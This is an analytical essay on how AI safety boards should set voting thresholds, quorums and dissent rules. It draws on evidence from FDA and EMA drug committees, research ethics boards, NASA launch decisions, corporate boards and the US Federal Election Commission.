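A group can make the wrong decision without any disagreement if its members hold different information. Suppose each of seven board members has read the same three favourable test results and one unfavourable result that nobody else has seen. Each has seen mostly favourable results, so a first vote could be 7–0 for releasing the model. Together, however, they have three favourable results and seven unfavourable ones, a situation psychologists call a hidden profile.

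*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether early disagreement helps groups make better decisions. In the experiment, 135 groups of three each chose among four job candidates. A group could identify the best candidate only by combining its members' information. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began in disagreement did better, even when every member was wrong, and did better still when one member already preferred the best candidate. Disagreement led to more intense discussion, which brought out more of the information.

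This is a reason for a safety board to have members write down a provisional view before they meet. If the views differ, the board can start with the differences. If all seven agree, the chair could ask each member for a fact that the others may not have, because the agreement may reflect only the material they share. Groups in general seem to need such a question. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups spent far more time on shared information than on information that only one member had. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the information from the start.

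A board whose members all agree might appoint somebody to argue the other side. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared three versions of this role with a person who really disagreed. The real dissenter prompted more original solutions than any of the assigned devil's advocates. Colleagues may take an objection less seriously when they know the speaker has been told to make it.

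The role can still be useful. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they received only an expert's recommendation. A board that gets one recommendation from the company's safety staff is in a similar position to the people who heard only from the expert, so an assigned critic is probably better than none. But if a company fills the board with people who agree, it cannot expect an assigned critic to replace a member who holds a different view.

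These studies of dissent examined disagreement that colleagues hear before they decide, so they support having members draft their objections before the vote. None of the studies tested a minority report.

### Published votes and the sharing of information

Publishing dissents could make members less candid in discussion. Fehrler and Hughes tested this in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2018). Their committee members had information of varying accuracy and wanted to appear competent. Members talked and then voted. The experimenters varied how much an outside observer could see, from the group's decision alone to the individual votes and the discussion.

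Transparency made committees worse at combining what their members knew, both in discussion and in the vote. Members who want to look well informed have a reason to avoid admitting that their evidence is weak or changing their minds in front of an audience. Participants revealed more under transparency than a purely self-interested model predicted, but transparency still changed the committees' error rates sharply.

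This experiment and the one by Renes and Visser, which found little sign of deliberate united fronts, suggest that the main danger of publicity is less honest discussion, rather than members agreeing to look unanimous. A board could keep its discussion private and publish the decision and a written dissent. This would remove one source of pressure, but publishing who voted which way would still create another.

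Members also did not have to gather their own information, so the experiment did not test whether a member who expects publicity would read the safety report more carefully, which is the benefit that Gersbach and Hahn's model predicts. The result is therefore not a general case for secrecy.

### Real juries and the conditions on a safety board

Recordings of real juries provide a partial check on the mock-jury experiments. Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005), in *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, analysed videos of 50 civil juries in Arizona, where six of eight jurors could return a verdict. These juries generally debated the issues at length, so the majority did not simply stop listening once it had six votes. But jurors knew they did not have to settle every disagreement, and some were dismissive of holdouts. When a verdict was not unanimous, jurors on both sides rated the deliberation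 as less thorough and their colleagues as less open-minded.

The ratings do not prove that the six-vote rule made deliberation worse, because all 50 juries used the same rule and the cases that split them may have been harder. Diamond and colleagues did find that the outvoted jurors were not irrational or eccentric, contrary to a common justification for letting a majority overrule them.

Evidence from criminal juries suggests that lone holdouts cause fewer deadlocks than people suppose. In a sample of juries that failed to agree, 58 percent ended with at least three holdouts. Allowing verdicts by ten votes out of twelve would therefore have left most deadlocks in place, reducing a typical rate of hung juries from 6.2 percent to 3.6 percent. A safety board that lowered its threshold from seven votes to six might similarly find that many of its deadlocks came from wider disagreements about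 the evidence or the acceptable risk.

Unlike jurors, who decide one case together, members of a safety board will meet again to review the next model. A member who forces a delay in March may need the same colleagues' votes in June, and may hope for reappointment or for work elsewhere in the industry. These pressures could make objecting riskier for a board member than for a student who earns about €13 for an afternoon in an experiment. They could also make members more careful about raising false alarms, because colleagues would remember them.

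The evidence available to voters differs even more between the experiments and a safety board. In the jar experiments, a computer draws each ball at random, and participants in Bonn could be sure that nobody had removed the red balls first. In the mock trials, both sides present their case to every juror. With a safety board, the company may choose the tests, write the summary and decide when members see it.

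## Expert committees in medicine, research ethics and spaceflight

Some expert committees already do much of what an AI safety board would do. They review evidence from people who want to do something risky, then vote on whether it may proceed. Their votes have serious consequences, and some committees publish the results. But few have changed their voting procedure, so it is usually impossible to tell what difference the procedure makes. In 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) became an exception when it changed how its advisory panels vote.

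### US drug advisory panels

The FDA convenes panels of outside experts for its hardest decisions about drugs and medical devices. The manufacturer and FDA staff write briefing papers and give presentations. The panel members discuss the evidence, usually for most of a day, and vote on questions the FDA has written, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA then makes the decision itself.

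Until August 2007, FDA panel members voted aloud, each explaining their vote before the next person spoke. Since then, they have pressed a button at the same time and explained their votes after seeing the tally. The FDA made the change to stop later voters from following earlier ones, which economists call herding.

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) used the change to estimate how common herding had been. In its model, around half of panel members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. About 9 percent of votes under the old procedure were cast this way, or roughly one vote per question on a panel of eleven. These figures are estimates because nobody can observe a member's private assessment. Temporary members herded more than standing members, so outside experts whom a safety board gives a vote on a single issue may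 defer to the regular members when the board most needs their independent view.

Chan and Markou's *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines what else changed, using data from 563 meetings and 1,091 votes between 1999 and 2016. The table gives the raw figures before and after the switch. A boxed warning is the FDA's most prominent safety warning on a drug's label.

| | One after another | All at once |
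|---|---|---|
| Votes that were unanimous | 45% | 26% |
| Drugs the panel recommended | 67% (78 of 116) | 72% (155 of 215) |
| Recommended and approved drugs later withdrawn | 8.6% (6 of 70) | 3.4% (5 of 145) |
| Such drugs later given a first boxed warning | 33% (14 of 43) | 9% (6 of 68) |

After adjusting for differences between the meetings, Chan and Markou estimate that the share of unanimous votes fell by about 12 percentage points instead of 19, and they attribute roughly half of that fall to broader discussions. Members who can't see their colleagues' votes before casting their own have more reason to ask them questions beforehand. The share of questions that members asked each other rose from 8.0 to 9.9 percent, and the quieter members spoke more. The measure of breadth is rather crude, because it depends on how widely the words in a transcript differ in meaning.

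The drop in withdrawals and warnings suggests that the panels also gave better advice, but the evidence for this is weaker. They did not achieve the drop by recommending fewer drugs. Only 11 drugs were withdrawn, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the new procedure about one time in ten. The fall in boxed warnings is too large to dismiss as chance, but newer drugs had had less time for problems to appear. All the panels switched at once, so there is no comparison group, and Congress gave the FDA new powers over drug safety the following month.

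Even so, a safety board should probably vote simultaneously, because it takes no extra time and leaves the threshold unchanged. Simultaneous voting does not remove every effect of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on a panel for heart devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats had them speak later were more likely to be in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted at once. This can still be consistent with the herding result, in which members join the majority, because the study left out unanimous votes, which successful herding would produce. A chair could vary who speaks first from one meeting to the next.

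### When the FDA overrules a panel

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval and colleagues, 2023) looked at 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021 and found that the FDA's actions matched its advisory panels' votes 88 percent of the time. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), which covers 2008 to 2015, found that disagreements between the FDA and its panels were related to how much the panel members agreed with one another. This does not prove that a lopsided vote persuades the agency, because clear evidence would produce both a lopsided vote and an FDA decision in the same direction.

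In that earlier period, the FDA was usually the stricter of the two. It made 62 unfavourable decisions after favourable votes, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Of these, 48 concerned new products, and 29 of those products later won approval. A refusal after a favourable vote therefore often only delayed approval, perhaps while the company gathered more data.

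The FDA more rarely approves a product against a negative vote. It did so six times between 2017 and 2022, according to Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*. Some of the votes it has overruled were close, such as an 8–5 vote against the cancer drug selinexor. But in 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after 10 of 11 panel members had voted against it. Several members resigned in protest, as Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* describes. Their resignations did not reverse the approval, though the manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024. Because the vote was public, outsiders could see that the FDA had overruled its advisers. If an AI company's advisory board votes in private, the company can overrule a similarly lopsided vote without outsiders finding out.

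The FDA can also avoid disagreement with its advisory panels by not consulting them. It referred 55 percent of the drugs it approved in 2010 to a panel, but 6 percent of those it approved in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from panels that vote on individual drugs. A high rate of agreement between the agency and its advisers means less if the agency chooses which cases they see. A safety board's charter should therefore specify which releases must go to a vote, or the company could send only the models it expects the board to approve.

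The comparison between FDA panels and AI safety boards is weakest on evidence. FDA staff analyse the manufacturer's data and present their own view, so a panel hears at least two interpretations of the same trials, while a safety board may hear only the company's. The FDA also writes the panel's questions, whereas an AI company might write the questions for its board. The wording could change the board's conclusion, because a member who is unsure would vote no to both "Has the company shown that the model is safe?" and "Is there evidence that the model is dangerous?"

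### The European medicines committee

The European Medicines Agency's committee for human medicines votes on whether a drug should go on sale across the European Union. Formally, it gives only an opinion, and the European Commission makes the binding decision. EMA's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024) gives one vote each to the members from the 27 EU countries and to up to five additional experts. The chair has no vote. Iceland and Norway send members who cannot vote, but the opinion states their positions separately.

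The quorum is two-thirds of the members eligible to vote, and an opinion needs the support of an absolute majority of those eligible. With all 32 seats filled, the quorum is 22 members and an opinion needs 17 votes. If only 22 members vote, 17 votes is 77 percent of them, so six opponents can block an opinion, compared with 16 at full attendance. Members cannot abstain unless they have a conflict of interest.

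Each member who attends may also hold one absent colleague's proxy, provided the colleague's alternate cannot attend either. In principle, eleven people could make up the quorum of 22, and nine people holding eight proxies could cast the 17 votes needed. The limit of one proxy each at least prevents a single member from collecting a majority. On a seven-member safety board with the same rule, two members each holding a proxy would have an absolute majority, so a small board has more reason to ban proxies.

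If no absolute majority favours granting, changing, suspending or withdrawing a medicine's authorisation, the committee's opinion counts as negative. This is cautious for a new medicine, because a deadlock means the committee recommends against it. It is less cautious for a medicine already on sale, because a deadlock over suspension counts as an opinion against suspending it. A seven-member safety board that copied this rule would need four votes to release a model and four to withdraw it after problems appeared. With one member absent and the others split 3–3, the board could neither release a new model nor withdraw one already released. To be cautious in both cases, it would need a separate rule for withdrawals, such as letting three members suspend a model until the next meeting.

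The committee tries to reach consensus first, and the chair decides when a vote is necessary. Members who still disagree must give their reasons in writing. The opinion includes their names and reasons, and EMA must publish the reasons along with the other documents on the medicine. This procedure comes close to combining majority voting with published dissent, which nobody appears to have proposed for AI boards. Published reasons are more useful than a vote count because readers can check the objections against what later happens to the medicine. But the procedure does not record doubts that members drop to reach consensus, and some members may drop theirs to keep their names out of print.

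EMA has faster procedures for emergencies. It can call an extra meeting, with the same two-thirds quorum, or circulate a draft opinion and give members a deadline for objections. If someone raises a serious objection, the chair decides whether to postpone the matter to the next meeting. A draft passes more easily under this written procedure when members don't respond, so a company facing a launch date would find such a procedure attractive. A safety board might therefore allow it for urgent restrictions but not for releases.

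A manufacturer that receives an unfavourable opinion can ask for a re-examination and choose which points the committee reconsiders. A different member leads the re-examination, which uses the same data. In 2024 the committee recommended against the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, but after a re-examination it recommended the drug for a narrower group of patients. The procedure can correct mistaken refusals, but it will seldom correct mistaken approvals because manufacturers are unlikely to challenge them. An AI board that offered companies an appeal could also let two outvoted members request one.

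These rules date from a February 2024 revision and may change again. The EU published new medicines legislation in December 2026 (EMA, 2026), which EMA expected to apply in full two years after entering into force (*Minutes of the 132nd meeting of the Management Board*, 2026). The reform cuts EMA's scientific committees for human medicines from five to two but keeps this committee.

### Research ethics boards

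In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts. The Common Rule, the regulation that governs these boards, requires at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and somebody with no other connection to the institution. A majority of the members, including at least one non-scientist, must attend a meeting, and a study needs the approval of a majority of those present.

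On a board of seven, four members can therefore hold a valid meeting if one of them is a non-scientist, and three of the four can approve a study. If the board has only one non-scientist, that member has an unwritten veto, because the board cannot approve anything after they leave the room. Under a similar rule, the only independent security expert on an AI safety board could block a model by leaving if the board must approve each release. If the board can only halt releases, the expert could prevent a halt by staying away. A board whose charter requires a certain kind of member should therefore have at least two members who qualify, or appoint an alternate.

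The Common Rule does not require the unaffiliated member to attend, unless that person is also the only non-scientist. A board can therefore approve a study at a meeting where everyone present works for the institution. A safety board that wanted its outside members to act as a check on the company would have to require their attendance for a quorum.

Members can also attend a meeting without taking part in it. In *The Silent Majority*, Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012) recorded review board meetings at leading American medical centres and found that the chair and the members assigned to review a study did most of the talking. If five of seven members say almost nothing, a 7–0 vote may reflect the judgement of two people. Assigning a company outsider as one of the main reviewers would probably give the outsider more influence than just requiring them to attend. Figures on split votes are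 scarce because boards must record how many members voted for and against but need not publish these counts. Their minutes must also summarise controversial issues and how the board resolved them, though the Common Rule does not provide for a minority report.

Under the Common Rule, officials at a university or hospital can block a study that the review board has approved, but they cannot allow one that it has not approved. An AI company could usefully adopt the same limit, which would let the chief executive cancel a release that its board had voted for, but not go ahead with one that the board had voted against.

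Committees that oversee animal research have stronger protections for dissenters. The US Animal Welfare Act regulations require each committee to inspect its institution's facilities and review its animal programme every six months. A majority of the committee must sign the report, which must include any minority views and goes to the official responsible for the programme. The committee does not have to attach minority views to its decisions on individual experiments, so an outvoted member's objection to a single study may never reach that official.

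The same regulations allow one designated reviewer to approve an experiment, but only if no member asks for full committee review. On an AI board, the same rule would make it harder for a company to get a risky model past a single reviewer by calling it a minor update, as long as every member could see the list of pending updates.

None of these rules ensures that a committee's judgements are reliable. For *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research* (2001), Plous and Herzog had a second committee, at a different institution, review each of 150 research proposals from 50 American institutions. The second committee's decisions agreed with the first's no more often than chance would predict. All these committees worked under the same federal rules, so the membership and the local interpretation of the standards must have made a large difference. Safety boards have even less settled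 standards, so two boards using the same threshold could read the same report and reach opposite decisions about the model.

### NASA's launch polls and dissent procedure

In the final hours before a launch, NASA's launch director asks each station in turn whether it is "go" or "no-go". One no-go stops the countdown until somebody resolves the problem. The poll is a unanimity rule in which the default is not to launch, and it works partly because a postponement may last only a day or two.

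It also differs from most board votes because each person reports on a different part of the launch. The engineer in charge of the fuel system reports on the fuel system, and the weather officer reports on the weather. They need to be unanimous because one failed part can destroy the rocket. Unanimity isn't necessary when everyone is judging the same overall risk, and requiring it can block many safe launches. A safety board could use both rules. The people responsible for checking protection against theft and safeguards against biological misuse, for example, would each have to certify their part, and the board would then decide by majority whether the overall risk was acceptable.

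A poll does not help if it leaves out the people who object. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, recommended against launching below 53°F, and the forecast was far colder. After NASA officials challenged the recommendation, Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. One senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then polled only themselves, and all four supported the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

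The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about Thiokol's initial recommendation against it or the engineers' continuing opposition. The Thiokol managers' vote was unanimous, so a stricter threshold would have made no difference. A rule about who had to be polled, or one requiring that the engineers' objection be sent to the officials above, might have helped. An AI company could make the same mistake if its safety staff disagreed about a model but the board received only the safety department's final recommendation.

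In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. One engineer wrote a strongly worded email about the decision but never sent it to the managers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. They could not prove it without the images. A safety board that can halt a release only after showing that a model is dangerous may face the same difficulty if the company decides which tests to run.

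NASA now has a formal procedure for dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while still disagreeing, or ask for a formal review. In a review, both sides jointly present the facts and their positions to the next level of management. If that does not settle the matter, the dissenter can appeal further, up to the head of the agency. Unlike a minority report that stays on file, this procedure takes the objection to somebody who can change the decision. NASA also has engineering, safety and health authorities whose funding and reporting lines are separate from those of the projects they oversee.

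At a 2006 review before the launch of the shuttle Discovery, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recommended against launching because they were still worried about foam. Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch anyway. The two recorded their objections but did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, although one safe flight is weak evidence that the risk was acceptable. Everybody involved knew who had objected and why, and Griffin had to take responsibility for overruling them. But he was also responsible for the shuttle programme's schedule, which is a weakness in a process where appeals end with the administrator. An appeal that ends with the chief executive of an AI company would have the same weakness, so it would be better to let dissenters appeal to independent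 directors.

### The replacement of the US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should get. Its votes affect insurance coverage and determine which vaccines a federal programme provides for children. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members and appointed new ones. The new committee voted to downgrade several recommendations, including those for COVID-19 vaccines and for vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B.

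No voting threshold could have prevented this. A requirement for 12 votes out of 17, or even for unanimity, protects a minority only while its members keep their seats. An official who can replace the entire committee can get a 17–0 vote under any rule, and so can a company that can dismiss its safety board at will. A high threshold may then be misleading, because outsiders could take a unanimous vote as a sign that the board had strong evidence. Fixed terms that end in different years would protect a board better, as would requiring a special reason for removal, which Schuett and colleagues recommend.

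The committee's members did not stop the change, but a court later reversed part of it. On March 16, 2026, about nine months after the removals, a federal judge ruled that Kennedy had broken a law requiring such committees to be balanced. The judge blocked 13 appointees and set aside the new committee's votes, according to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. That law would not normally cover a private company's board. The board's former members might have no way to challenge their removal unless its charter or a contract gives somebody the right to sue.

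The ruling left the country without a working committee. The government argued that the ruling had deprived the committee of a quorum, which some public commissions have also lacked. By early October the committee had cancelled two meetings and was likely to cancel a third. The government appealed only against the block on the appointees, and some of the appeal judges questioned whether the lower court had adequately explained the block. In November IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) described unresolved questions about measles and seasonal respiratory vaccines. Medical societies had published their own recommendations, but these could not fill the committee's federal role. The health department was accepting nominations for new members until the end of December.

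When a committee cannot meet, whatever was in force before stays in force. For vaccines, this kept older recommendations in place but delayed new ones. An AI company that needs its board's approval for releases would have a reason to replace dismissed members quickly, but one whose board can only halt releases would gain from dismissing members or leaving seats empty. A charter could prevent this by suspending releases whenever the board lacks a quorum, or by keeping old members in office until their successors take over.

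Kennedy's department also narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines through a new charter in June 2026, as IDSA Reporter noted. A company could likewise narrow a safety board's role without dismissing anyone or changing the threshold, for example by removing internal use of new models from the list of decisions that need a vote. The safety board's charter should therefore require the board's consent to any change in its powers, by at least as many votes as it needs to approve a release.

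## Company boards and public commissions

When an AI safety board is a committee of a company's directors, company law supplies many of the voting rules that the company's own documents leave out. Other safety boards have to write all their own rules, and they can use company law as a tested set to copy or avoid. Public commissions show what can happen when members split along party lines or when seats stay empty.

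### Delaware's default rules

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a quorum is a majority of the total number of directors, and a majority of those present can act. On a board of seven, four directors can meet and three can decide. A company's documents can raise either threshold, and its bylaws can lower the quorum to as little as one-third, which would let three of the seven directors meet and two decide.

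A committee's quorum is a majority of the directors serving on it, so empty seats don't count. Vacancies make a quorum easier to reach on a committee but harder on the full board. A committee can consist of one director, so a company could lawfully give the release decision to a single person and still call it a committee decision. The company's certificate of incorporation can also give some directors more votes than others.

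Delaware law handles conflicts of interest by leaving conflicted directors out of the total used to calculate a majority. If a director has a personal interest in a transaction, a majority of the disinterested directors can protect it from legal challenge by approving it, even if they are too few for a quorum. If most of the board is conflicted, the decision goes to a committee of at least two disinterested directors. A safety board could copy this rule so that recusals don't make a halt harder to pass.

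The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. A director who votes for a release after reading the company's briefing therefore has little legal reason to ask for an independent test. Yet a misleading briefing is among the errors that a higher voting threshold is least likely to correct.

### Decisions without a meeting

Delaware directors can act without meeting, by email for example, but only if every one of them consents. A company could send its board a proposal at noon to release an AI model and have approval by one o'clock. If a single director refuses or doesn't answer, the board has to meet to discuss the proposal, but an ordinary majority can then approve it. For a board facing a launch date, this is a better rule than the European medicines committee's written procedure, under which a draft passes more easily when members don't respond.

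Written consent leaves no room for dissent because every director must sign. A director with a slight doubt has to either sign or make the whole board meet. A charter could remove that pressure by requiring a meeting for every release. The delay need not be long, because Delaware lets directors meet by phone or video unless the company's documents forbid it.

If a board has too few directors left for a quorum, the remaining directors cannot act by unanimous written consent instead. In an opinion published by Delaware Courts, the only remaining director on a three-seat board had issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a $150,000 salary. The judge found that he could not do this at a meeting, because one person was not a majority of three seats, and that he could not do it by written consent either.

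### The presumption of assent

Many other states base their company law on the Model Business Corporation Act, a template maintained by an American Bar Association committee. It presumes that a director who attends a meeting agrees with whatever the board does there. Arizona Legislature's *Quorum and voting* has the same presumption, but directors can avoid it by objecting at the start to holding the meeting, having their dissent or abstention entered in the minutes, or delivering written notice of it. Vermont's version for nonprofit organisations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Quorum and voting*, requires the written notice before the meeting adjourns and denies this protection to anyone who voted in favour.

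The presumption gives directors a legal reason to record their disagreement. If someone later sues over the decision, a director whose dissent is in the minutes may escape the responsibility shared by those who kept quiet. Section 141 of Delaware's corporation law has no such presumption, though another section protects directors who record their dissent when the board approves an unlawful dividend.

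These rules produce a recorded dissent rather than a minority report, because the director need not give a reason. The deadline is also a problem for technical decisions, because a member who votes for a release and finds a worrying result in an appendix the next morning is too late to dissent. A safety board could give its members another day to change their votes or add reasons, provided the company cannot release the model in the meantime.

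### How often directors dissent

Boards rarely let outsiders see their minutes, but *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses a full year of minutes from each of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake, covering 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. For every issue, the researchers coded whether the directors agreed with the chief executive and with each other.

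In the average company, 3.3 percent of decisions were not unanimous. The whole sample contained only about thirty split votes. Boards rejected the chief executive's proposal outright in 0.9 percent of decisions and partly in another 1.5 percent. Management presented boards with a single option 99 percent of the time.

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that directors disagreed in discussion much more often than they voted against each other, and that those in the minority often voted with the majority in the end. At two companies, the board thought the proposed budget was far too high. One board made the chief executive write a new budget. At the other company, the chief executive replied that the board's interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved the original budget. A safety board could face the same tactic if an executive treats a vote against a release as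 a vote against the company's leadership.

Boards also had some influence without voting no. They asked for more information on 8 percent of issues and changed or initiated something on about another 8 percent. In 63 percent of meetings, they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal. A count of split votes would omit almost all of this activity, as well as the occasions when OpenAI's safety committee delayed a model by asking for information.

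Each extra director at a meeting raised the likelihood of a split vote by about 28 percent. Larger boards may therefore produce more recorded dissent even if their members are no more willing to object.

These were mostly state-owned companies whose directors received a small fee per meeting, so private boards may behave differently. But dissent was even rarer at listed companies in China, which since 2004 have had to disclose the name and reasons of any independent director who votes against a proposal or abstains. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, examined 878,193 proposals from 2004 to 2019 and found an average dissent rate of 0.27 percent.

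By comparison, about three-quarters of FDA advisory panel votes were split after the panels began voting simultaneously. The difference is partly that the FDA sends its panels hard cases, while much of a company board's business is routine. FDA panel members also don't work with the manufacturer every month or owe it their seats. If a safety board behaves like a company board, requiring five votes instead of four will seldom change a result, because the members will have settled their differences or given up before they vote.

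### Who dissents and what happens to them

Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, studied the 859 Chinese proposals between 2004 and 2012 on which at least one independent director dissented. They compared directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies could not explain the results.

About 70 percent of these proposals drew an objection from only one director, and 92 percent of the proposals passed. The typical board had nine directors, three of them independent. If all three independent directors objected, they would lose 6–3, and the six votes in favor would also meet a two-thirds threshold. They could block a proposal only if it needed at least seven votes to pass.

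Directors in their first term, who could still be reappointed, were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than colleagues in their second and last term. The average dissent rate on these split proposals was 34 percent. Younger directors dissented more than older ones, and well-known directors more than obscure ones. Lawyers were the most likely to object, and chief executives of other companies the least. Directors with social ties to the company's leaders, such as having studied at the same university at about the same time, also objected less.

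This is evidence for giving safety board members one long, nonrenewable term. It also suggests that a company could reduce dissent without changing the voting rules, by choosing executives from friendly firms.

Dissenting directors were more likely to lose their seats. Companies reappointed 45 percent of dissenters and 56 percent of the others, and 10.7 percent of dissenters left before their term ended, compared with 7.1 percent of their colleagues. However, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies over the next three years, roughly enough to make up for the seats they lost. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, another study of Chinese companies, by contrast, found that vigilant directors tended to lose directorships and that the market did not reward them in the long run.

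An AI board member can rely even less on such a reward. China has thousands of listed companies, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and a member who has blocked one company's release may not appeal to the others.

Legal protection seems to have mattered too. When regulators punished a company, they also penalised 44 percent of its independent directors. Dissent reduced a director's chance of a penalty to about 31 percent. Ding and colleagues found that directors became more likely to dissent after regulators penalised a former colleague at another company, and the effect lasted five years. Their dissent rate rose by about half a percentage point, which is large compared with an average of 0.27 percent, but it stayed below 1 percent. Companies with such a director were later less likely to be punished, so the extra dissent probably wasn't just self-protection.

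Dissent rarely blocked anything, but it had effects outside the boardroom. Jiang and colleagues found that after directors dissented, news coverage jumped, share prices fell by 2 to 2.6 percent on average, banks lent less and regulators imposed more sanctions. Some of these problems would probably have come to light anyway, since directors object more at troubled companies. But if published dissent can lower a company's share price, a safety board member who expects to be outvoted has some bargaining power before the vote, and the company has more reason to press that member to agree or to pick someone else next time.

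### Deadlock at the Federal Election Commission

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the law on money in federal election campaigns. Congress created it in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, and gave it six seats. No more than three commissioners may belong to the same party, and most important actions need four votes (Garrett, 2025, *Federal Election Commission*). The commission has usually had three members from each side, so neither side can take those actions without a vote from the other.

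Defenders of this rule usually say it prevents the party in power from using the agency to investigate its opponents. On this view, a 3–3 split is sometimes the intended result. In The New York Times' *The Senate confirmed three people to the Federal Election Commission*, the former Republican commissioner Caroline Hunter called the frequent stalemates a function of the bipartisan structure. Critics, including another former Republican commissioner, Trevor Potter, blamed some Republicans' lack of interest in enforcing the law against anyone, whatever their party.

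The record gives the critics some support. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, reported in 2017 that the commission had deadlocked on 2.9 percent of substantive votes in the enforcement cases it closed in 2006, and on more than 30 percent in 2016. These figures depend on which votes are counted, and Republican commissioners pointed out that the parties still agreed on most matters. But the threshold was four votes in both years, so it cannot explain the increase by itself. The members had become less willing to agree. They disagreed about how far to enforce the law, a simpler cause of deadlock than the bargaining over future policies in Donaldson and colleagues' model.

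A deadlock at the US Federal Election Commission favours whoever is under investigation, because the commission cannot proceed. An AI safety board split evenly between members chosen by the company and members chosen by outsiders would have the same weakness if its only power were to halt releases, since the company's half could block any halt.

The four-vote rule also gives a lot of power to any member willing to vote with the other party. In 2024, three Republicans and one Democrat began voting together to loosen limits on how politicians and parties raise and spend money, according to AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024). Their votes ended the deadlock and led to major changes, though the threshold stayed the same. A company facing an evenly divided safety board likewise needs to win over only one outsider.

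When a split vote at the Federal Election Commission (FEC) ends an enforcement case, the commissioners who voted against proceeding are expected to explain why, and a court that reviews the dismissal treats their explanation as the agency's own. On most boards, by contrast, the losing side writes the minority report. A safety board could usefully adopt the FEC's practice by requiring a minority that blocks a release or a halt to give its reasons.

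### Boards without a quorum

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) needs four votes to make policy, so it cannot do so with fewer than four commissioners. Garrett counts four periods in which this has happened. The first three lasted between six and nine months. The fourth began at the end of April 2025, after one commissioner resigned, President Trump removed another, and a third left when his term expired. The commission still had only two members on December 2, 2026, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). A Senate committee had just approved two nominees. If confirmed, they would bring the commission back to four members, and any one commissioner could then block a decision that needs four votes.

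By then more than 300 cases were waiting, and nearly a third of them were approaching the five-year limit for bringing a case. If the commission did not regain enough members in time, it could permanently lose the chance to enforce the law in those cases. It could not even authorise its own defence in court, according to FEC's *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), submitted to a judge in April. An AI company could exploit a similar gap in a safety board's rules by challenging an earlier halt when the board had too few members to defend it.

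The FEC has a fallback procedure for some business when it has fewer than four members. A majority of the remaining commissioners can approve a motion, but not if all the votes in favour come from one party. This keeps a party from gaining control through vacancies. But since October 2025 the only two commissioners have both been Democrats, so they can't pass anything under this procedure.

The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, has five seats and a quorum of three. In December 2007 it had four members, two of whom were about to leave. To keep deciding cases after they left, it delegated its powers to a group of three members, one of whom left days later. The remaining two, a Democrat and a Republican, relied on a rule that two members were a quorum of such a group, and decided nearly 600 cases over 27 months. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB*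 (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the group itself had to keep three members, which put those decisions in doubt even though the two members had agreed on them.

The labour board lost its quorum again in January 2025, when Trump dismissed a member and left it with two. This time, regional officials could keep running union elections under powers the board had delegated decades earlier, but nobody could decide appeals that required the board. The Senate restored the quorum by confirming two new members in December 2025.

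The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews US counterterrorism programmes, also has five seats and a quorum of three. One seat was already vacant when Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving a single Republican. A federal judge ruled in May that removing two of them was unlawful, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold. The dismissals left the board unable to adopt reports on the surveillance programmes it was supposed to check, but did not cancel the programmes themselves.

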